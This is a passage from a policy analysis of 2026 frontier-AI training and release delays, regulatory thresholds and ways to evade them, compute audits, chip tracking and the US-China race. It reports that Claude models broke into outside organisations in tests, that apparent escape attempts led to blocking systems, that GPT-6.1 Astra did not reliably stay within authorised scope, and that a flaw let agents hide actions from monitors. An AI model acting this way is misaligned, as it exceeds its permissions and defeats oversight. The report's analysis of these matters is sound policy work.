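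The public did not learn until 23 October that the pause had ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. The pause clearly helped OpenAI find real problems, but it is much less certain that the company fixed enough of them to justify restarting, because it set the criteria itself and judged whether it had met them.

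OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in those tests. KTVU dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to concerns among OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI might have to retrain the model, restrict what it can do or move on to a successor, because an 11-day repair to the computing systems can't fix a model that does not reliably stay within its scope.

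### Anthropic postpones its next model

After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic reported on 30 July that its Claude models had also broken into three outside organisations during tests. It then paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. According to Fortune, the company also built a system to block apparent escape attempts and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters.

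On 30 November Amodei announced the longer delay mentioned earlier, to give Anthropic time to improve security and alignment before pre-training its next model. Pre-training would start in January instead of November, or later if the company was not satisfied by then. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

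Press accounts sometimes conflate this with a separate decision about releases. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that didn't meet its standards, and limited internal use of one model while it finished testing. Anthropic did not halt all new products. It had announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept updating its top models in recent months.

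Much of the work during the delay concerns security. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models and a plan to replace outside software with programs written in-house. Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious. Amodei says other companies are finding issues on a similar scale.

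Before Anthropic adopts a major new training method, it now checks whether the method would make a model harder to monitor. This kind of check suits the stage before pre-training because it doesn't require the finished model. But Anthropic has set no public standard for ending the delay, so outsiders won't be able to tell in January whether the company has met its goals or lowered them.

#### The 14-day wait

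As an experiment, Anthropic keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

The difference between a 14-day and a 90-day wait would be large for a company that trains new models often. If Anthropic finished four such models a year, a 14-day wait would put its newest model off limits to capabilities research for 56 days a year, which would barely slow the research. A 90-day wait would raise that to 360 days, so the researchers would nearly always be working with the previous model.

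Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier, and it announced the rule too recently for anyone to know how it works in practice.

### The cases compared

| What was held back | Who imposed the delay | How long | What had to be shown | What then went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos-class models | Anthropic | February to June | Stronger cyber safeguards | Fable 5, with added safeguards |
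| Models covered by the June order | Developers, by agreement with the government | Up to 30 days each | Secret | Release to chosen partners |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | 12 June to 1 July | No published test | Both models returned |
| Broad launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 26 June to 8 July | No published test | Government cleared the launch |
| Some reinforcement learning at OpenAI | OpenAI | Two weeks for some training, until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger controls, in OpenAI's judgement | OpenAI lifted both holds |
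| Higher-risk training environments | Anthropic | Several weeks in summer | Stronger controls, in Anthropic's judgement | Few details |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's top models | OpenAI | 11 days, to 1 October | Repair of flaws found in its own tests | Training without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | From 28 September, with no known end date | Reliable behaviour within authorised limits | Unknown |
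| General release of some advanced models | Anthropic | Dates unknown | Anthropic's own safety standards | Unclear, though other models came out |
| Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, to January | Enough progress on security and alignment | Not yet started |
| Use of new models to help build successors | Anthropic | 14 days each | Nothing beyond the passage of time | Use in capabilities research |

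### What the delays changed

GPT-5.6 seems the closest to a case where only the date changed. With Mythos, the public also received a version with stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's September pause led it to train its models without internet access. Neither improvement can be credited to the delay alone, because Anthropic might have added the same safeguards without a four-month hold, and OpenAI would have wanted to fix a known security flaw anyway. Holding the models back did prevent the companies from using or selling them before the work was done.

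Anthropic also reassigned many staff alongside its delays. It had been transferring product engineers to security since April, about 150 in all according to Fortune. In November, it announced that it had moved dozens of technical staff in recent months, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. These figures may overlap. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the first group will do safety and security work indefinitely. If so, the transfers could slow Anthropic's next few models more than the six-week delay does.

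Much less is known about the chips. For the developer with 100,000 chips in earlier examples, 11 idle days would cost about $53 million. OpenAI probably lost less per chip, because it could use some of them to run its security tests and serve customers. Anthropic has continued its smaller research projects, which may use some of the computing power it had set aside for pre-training. If this research produces better training methods, the delayed model could be more capable than the one Anthropic would have started in November. At the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, six weeks of progress would reduce the computing power needed for the same model by about 12%.

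The delay comes while Anthropic's research is moving unusually fast. METR reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If that speed applied to the postponed work, six weeks would now produce about as much progress as 12 weeks did a year earlier.

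None of the completed delays is known to have ended a project, which is unsurprising because they were short. At the 6% monthly decay rate assumed earlier, a model loses about 2% of its value in 12 days, 8% in six weeks and 22% in four months. The $139 million run in the first example remained profitable after a year. GPT-6.1 Astra could be an exception if OpenAI never releases it, but the cause would be the model's behaviour more than the cost of waiting, and the company might still use much of what it learned in its next model.

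Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day the November delay was announced, so investors apparently didn't expect it to do the company much harm. Weekend rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption could also have contributed to the rise, as could the shares' earlier large fall from their first-day peak.

These cases are too few and too unusual to predict how a licensing system would affect developers. They come from two of the richest AI companies, which can survive a wait that might bankrupt a start-up. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and they choose which delays to announce. A company could call a technical delay a safety measure, or abandon a dangerous project without mentioning it. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would otherwise have trained in November, or whether GPT-5.6 would have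 caused harm if it had been available in the 12 days before its clearance.

### What rivals released in the meantime

Other companies carried on during OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, though it restricted access at first. Both companies must have done most of the work before OpenAI stopped, so the timing of these announcements isn't evidence that they sped up to exploit the pause.

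The government's delays in June were less one-sided because they affected both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI might have won customers from Anthropic by launching GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline, but officials held back the broad launch until a week after Fable returned. OpenAI could still sell its older models, so the two delays didn't cancel out completely.

Anthropic's six-week postponement has no such counterpart. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and its rivals kept working at the same speed, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead.

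## Ways around the gate, and what rivals abroad would do

A developer can make substantial progress while one of its training runs is on hold. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues during the delay. He thinks his group's forecasting model slightly understates the effect. In the same model, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new AI models in research would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

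Those estimates assume a developer that isn't trying to get around the delay. One that is has several options.

### Five ways to keep going

| What the developer does | Rule this defeats | Rule that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Trains just below the threshold | A fixed limit on compute | A limit that falls as methods improve, or tests of ability |
| Divides the work into smaller runs | A limit on each run or each cloud account | Adding up related runs and checking who owns each account |
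| Trains an existing model further | A limit that counts only pre-training | Counting later training, with a new review after large gains in ability |
| Spends more compute when using the model | Any limit on training compute | Tests with a generous compute budget, and controls on internal use |
| Trains in another country | A permit tied to the location of the chips | A rule that follows the company and any model it sells or uses at home |

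A developer loses very little by staying just below a threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ uses only 1% less compute and should produce nearly the same model. The developer may also be able to choose what it counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the work repeated after a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint. If a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on training and 2 × 10²⁵ on generating the data, it needs permission only if the data generation counts.

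Compute structuring means dividing up work to avoid regulation. A developer could split the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from earlier examples into four jobs at four cloud companies, with each job starting from the model saved at the end of the previous one. Each company would see a job of 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers can probably detect this kind of evasion. Detection would be harder if each provider had only a quarter of the evidence, so an authority would want to combine their records.

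A developer could also train many small models and have them work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. Adding up the models' training compute would help, but someone would have to decide which models belong to the same system.

Further training is a problem even in Europe and California, where it counts toward the compute total, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable with relatively little compute. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training could use another 20% of that amount for reinforcement learning and still finish below 10²⁶.

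The fourth method, using more compute when running a model, escapes every training threshold because it requires no training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a question at length before answering, which gives better answers when the user lets it use more compute. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and programming, although according to Ball and Ramakrishnan it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in a Californian bill vetoed that month. Running a model repeatedly also helps. If a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 5% of attempts, 100 independent attempts give a 99.4% chance of at least one success. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt would probably report that the model couldn't find an attack.

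A company can avoid a data-centre permit by training abroad, but not a rule that applies to the company wherever it trains. The EU's rules for AI developers already cover models sold in the EU, wherever they were trained. To escape such a rule, the company could transfer the project to a separate foreign owner that doesn't sell in the regulated market. The government would then have little influence over the project except through the supply of chips.

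Developers could also get around limits on how they divide their compute. Lifland and colleagues point out that a developer could have an outside company generate training data using the developer's own models, then take the data back. This would look like ordinary customer work in the developer's records. Lifland and colleagues would make developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on what their customers do, which would also rule out some harmless ways to improve a product.

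### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by applying the law to large developers instead of particular models. In their sample text, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion developing advanced, general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Such a company can't escape the law by training smaller models or using more compute on each answer.

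They compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. Some of the risks at an AI company also have little to do with any one model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the system that monitors the models. A rule that applies to the company as a whole can require precautions against both.

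If a law applied only to models with a proven dangerous ability, developers would have a good reason not to look for one. A spending threshold also avoids this problem. The threshold is easier for legislators to keep up to date, too, because the list of companies spending billions changes more slowly than the models do.

However, the trigger only identifies who has to follow the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the rules should be, and an authority that wanted to hold a particular run would still have to define which runs need permission. A developer could also carry out large runs while staying under the spending threshold. At the prices assumed here, it could do the $417 million run twice in a year and have $166 million left for everything else before it reached $1 billion. An authority could choose which companies to watch closely based on their spending, then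 choose which projects to hold based on measured ability. It would still need a compute threshold, or reports from cloud providers, to catch a smaller company attempting an unusually large run.

### What an authority has to see

To enforce a hold, an authority has to know that the run isn't happening somewhere else. Lifland says a company can deceive auditors by mislabelling the work on chips they know about, or by doing forbidden work on chips they don't. For a hold on one very large run, auditors mainly need a complete list of the company's chips and a way to recognise large training jobs. They need much more detail to enforce a ban on using a new model in research, because they have to know which model did each piece of work and where the results went.

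Verified compute disclosures, the audited reports behind the AI Futures Project's proposed cap on research compute, would provide that detail. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job's chip type, hours used, time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the datasets and any AI agent that started the job. When someone uses a finished model, it would record which model, how much text it processed and whether the results feed into training. It would also keep the text itself, unless an agreement with the customer forbids it.

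AI classifiers and human staff would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, its estimated error rate and any discrepancy the outside auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects it had not counted as capabilities research, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. Larsen and Dean want false reports to carry legal penalties, for instance by including the figures in the company's financial disclosures.

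They don't think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because a company under a strict limit would have too much to gain by cheating. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under significant pressure. That figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not a measured error rate. It depends on whether those measures can deal with the two problems that worry Larsen and Dean most: compute outside the company's records and capabilities work filed under another heading. Both can happen without anyone lying.

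Suppose 6% means that the developer with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 6,000. The 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would take almost four years on the hidden chips, so the hold on it would be fairly secure. But a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take only 48 days. Under a 15% cap on research compute, the hidden chips would raise the real share to 21%, 40% above the legal limit. The same error is therefore tolerable for a hold on the largest runs but quite damaging for a strict cap.

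### Tracking every chip

An audit of known companies won't find a secret data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hardware instead. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to prevent anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities until it is safe to do so, which might take decades.

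The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. This is far stricter than any current law. At the prices assumed earlier, a run at the upper limit costs about $1.4 million. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times as much compute as that limit allows.

Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inside those sites, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Tamper-resistant devices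 on the chips might later replace some visits. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, from AI Frontiers, suggests inspectors could reduce their workload by first checking the jobs that use the most compute.

At the chip speed assumed here, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 16-chip limit makes sense. But if the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, two years later the same chips could train an equivalent model in about 200 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, and use interviews and whistleblowers to check that researchers complied. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. They dislike restricting research but see no alternative, partly because a single discovery can save years of work. The transformer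 alone may have cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

Compute disclosures are much less intrusive than MIRI's scheme, and a government could require them from a handful of companies without negotiating a treaty. They show what a cooperative or well-audited company does with its chips. MIRI's scheme is for governments that expect one another to cheat. The danger to them depends on how many chips remain hidden. If inspectors found 99% of ten million chips, the missing 100,000 would be enough to equip the developer in these examples.

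### Would delay at home hand the lead to China?

One objection to staged approval is that if American companies wait and Chinese ones don't, the most powerful AI will come from an authoritarian state. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, making a short version of this argument: the United States is six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Amodei rejects a complete pause partly for this reason, though he supports slowing down. His company, Anthropic, argued in May 2026 that democracies have to lead in AI and that export controls on chips protect their advantage. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from those controls.

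An essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk discusses what Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed down. It estimates that China is about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories couldn't follow American work.

The first figure comes mainly from the research group Epoch, which compares the release dates of models with similar abilities and finds an average gap of about seven months. For the second, ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress, which estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how abilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should be worth about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese companies recover 6.5 of those months through distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one.

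The two methods give almost the same current gap, which is encouraging, though the estimate for distillation relies on scarce evidence, such as experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. 80,000 Hours also gives a gap of six and a half months and a 16-fold difference in compute, but those figures are so close to the institute's that they probably aren't independent confirmation. In a recent case that fits these estimates, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at hacking after about eight months.

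Release dates may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It also suspects that following American companies saves Chinese developers more than 6.5 months. Chinese developers can learn from published research, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for less.

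### Slowing training and delaying release

A limit on training slows American AI progress, while a delay before release lets developers continue their research and keeps the results from the public and from anyone who wants to copy them.

ChinaTalk expects limits on training to use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. By a rough calculation, the result depends on how much of the gap Chinese companies can recover by following. If every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, a 16-fold advantage worth 13 months implies about three and a quarter months per doubling. A 15% cap would cut American companies' research compute by a factor of 4.4. If Chinese companies cut nothing, the American advantage would fall to about 3.6-fold, worth six months. If Chinese companies still recover half of the gap by following, three months of the lead remain. If they can recover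 6.5 months regardless of the size of the gap, the lead disappears.

Delaying release carries less risk for the American lead. If following American models saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies hold each model for six months longer, Chinese developers have to learn from older models and lose roughly as much time. The real gap might therefore stay the same or even widen. But for a while, the American models on sale would be hardly better than Chinese ones, and some customers would switch. A release delay also protects the lead only if nobody steals the model before its release.

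### Do followers slow down too?

The best reason to think so is that Chinese companies depend heavily on American work. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slower American industry would leave them with weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. The dependence seems greatest in programming. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed in February that three Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax collected about 13 million of them, concentrating on programming by AI agents. In September a campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges. Chinese companies also have less money to replace this work with their own. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

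However, a follower benefits from the leader only until it catches up. Suppose China is six and a half months behind and the United States stops completely. If Chinese developers advance at the Americans' previous speed, they catch up in six and a half months. At half that speed, they catch up in 13 months. In either case, they then move ahead. They would also still have the methods already published or copied before the pause.

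American companies are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning, along with other defences, has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but a slowdown would do less to slow China, because Chinese companies would already be getting less from American models. ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will hold completely. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and an AI agent's actions on a customer's computer remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

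ChinaTalk doubts that China will make up the difference with more efficient methods, as some people expect, because companies with more chips can test more ideas and American companies can copy Chinese discoveries too. That seems right about the average pace of progress, but an unexpected breakthrough could still invalidate any forecast based on compute.

Overall, the evidence suggests that China would partially slow down. A delay of a few weeks, or a moderately longer wait before release, is unlikely to end the United States' lead, but a complete year-long halt probably would, unless China agreed to stop too.

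### What each kind of scheme could hold back

Acting alone, the United States could hold back its own companies and restrict who gets American chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if it paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that if companies agreed among themselves to slow down, a court could treat this as competitors restricting output, and that existing antitrust exemptions offer only partial protection. A law that applied to all of the companies would remove most of this legal risk.

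An allied scheme could also hold back runs that companies might otherwise move to Europe, Japan or the Gulf, if those governments took part. Its greater advantage is control over chips and the machines that make them. According to testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, China's best chips are much weaker than American ones and falling further behind, in significant part because of American and allied export controls. Those controls can limit how fast China adds computing power, but they can't stop it from training on chips it already has. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead because that would allow more time to manage risks and give the United States more influence in negotiations. A larger lead would also let the allies delay training runs for longer.

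Only an agreement that includes China could hold back Chinese runs directly. Even then, Scher and colleagues expect that a pact between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would last only a couple of years before another country's developers caught up. With wide participation, it could last as long as governments could locate the chips and restrain the research. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would therefore pause AI research now to show China that the United States is serious, try to negotiate, and resume as slowly as possible if the talks failed.

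This summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort of this kind. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, wrote in support of their letter that slowing down works only if countries do it together, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. So far, the United States and China have agreed on much less. Amodei mentions a hotline for reporting incidents.

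A more modest treaty might require each country only to declare large runs in advance and let the other monitor them. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares this case with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors sent to distinguish bomb tests from earthquakes could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Monitoring a training run poses the same problem, because the records that would prove a run is permitted may also reveal how to copy it. A country that expects a small lead to become permanent also has little reason to warn its rival.
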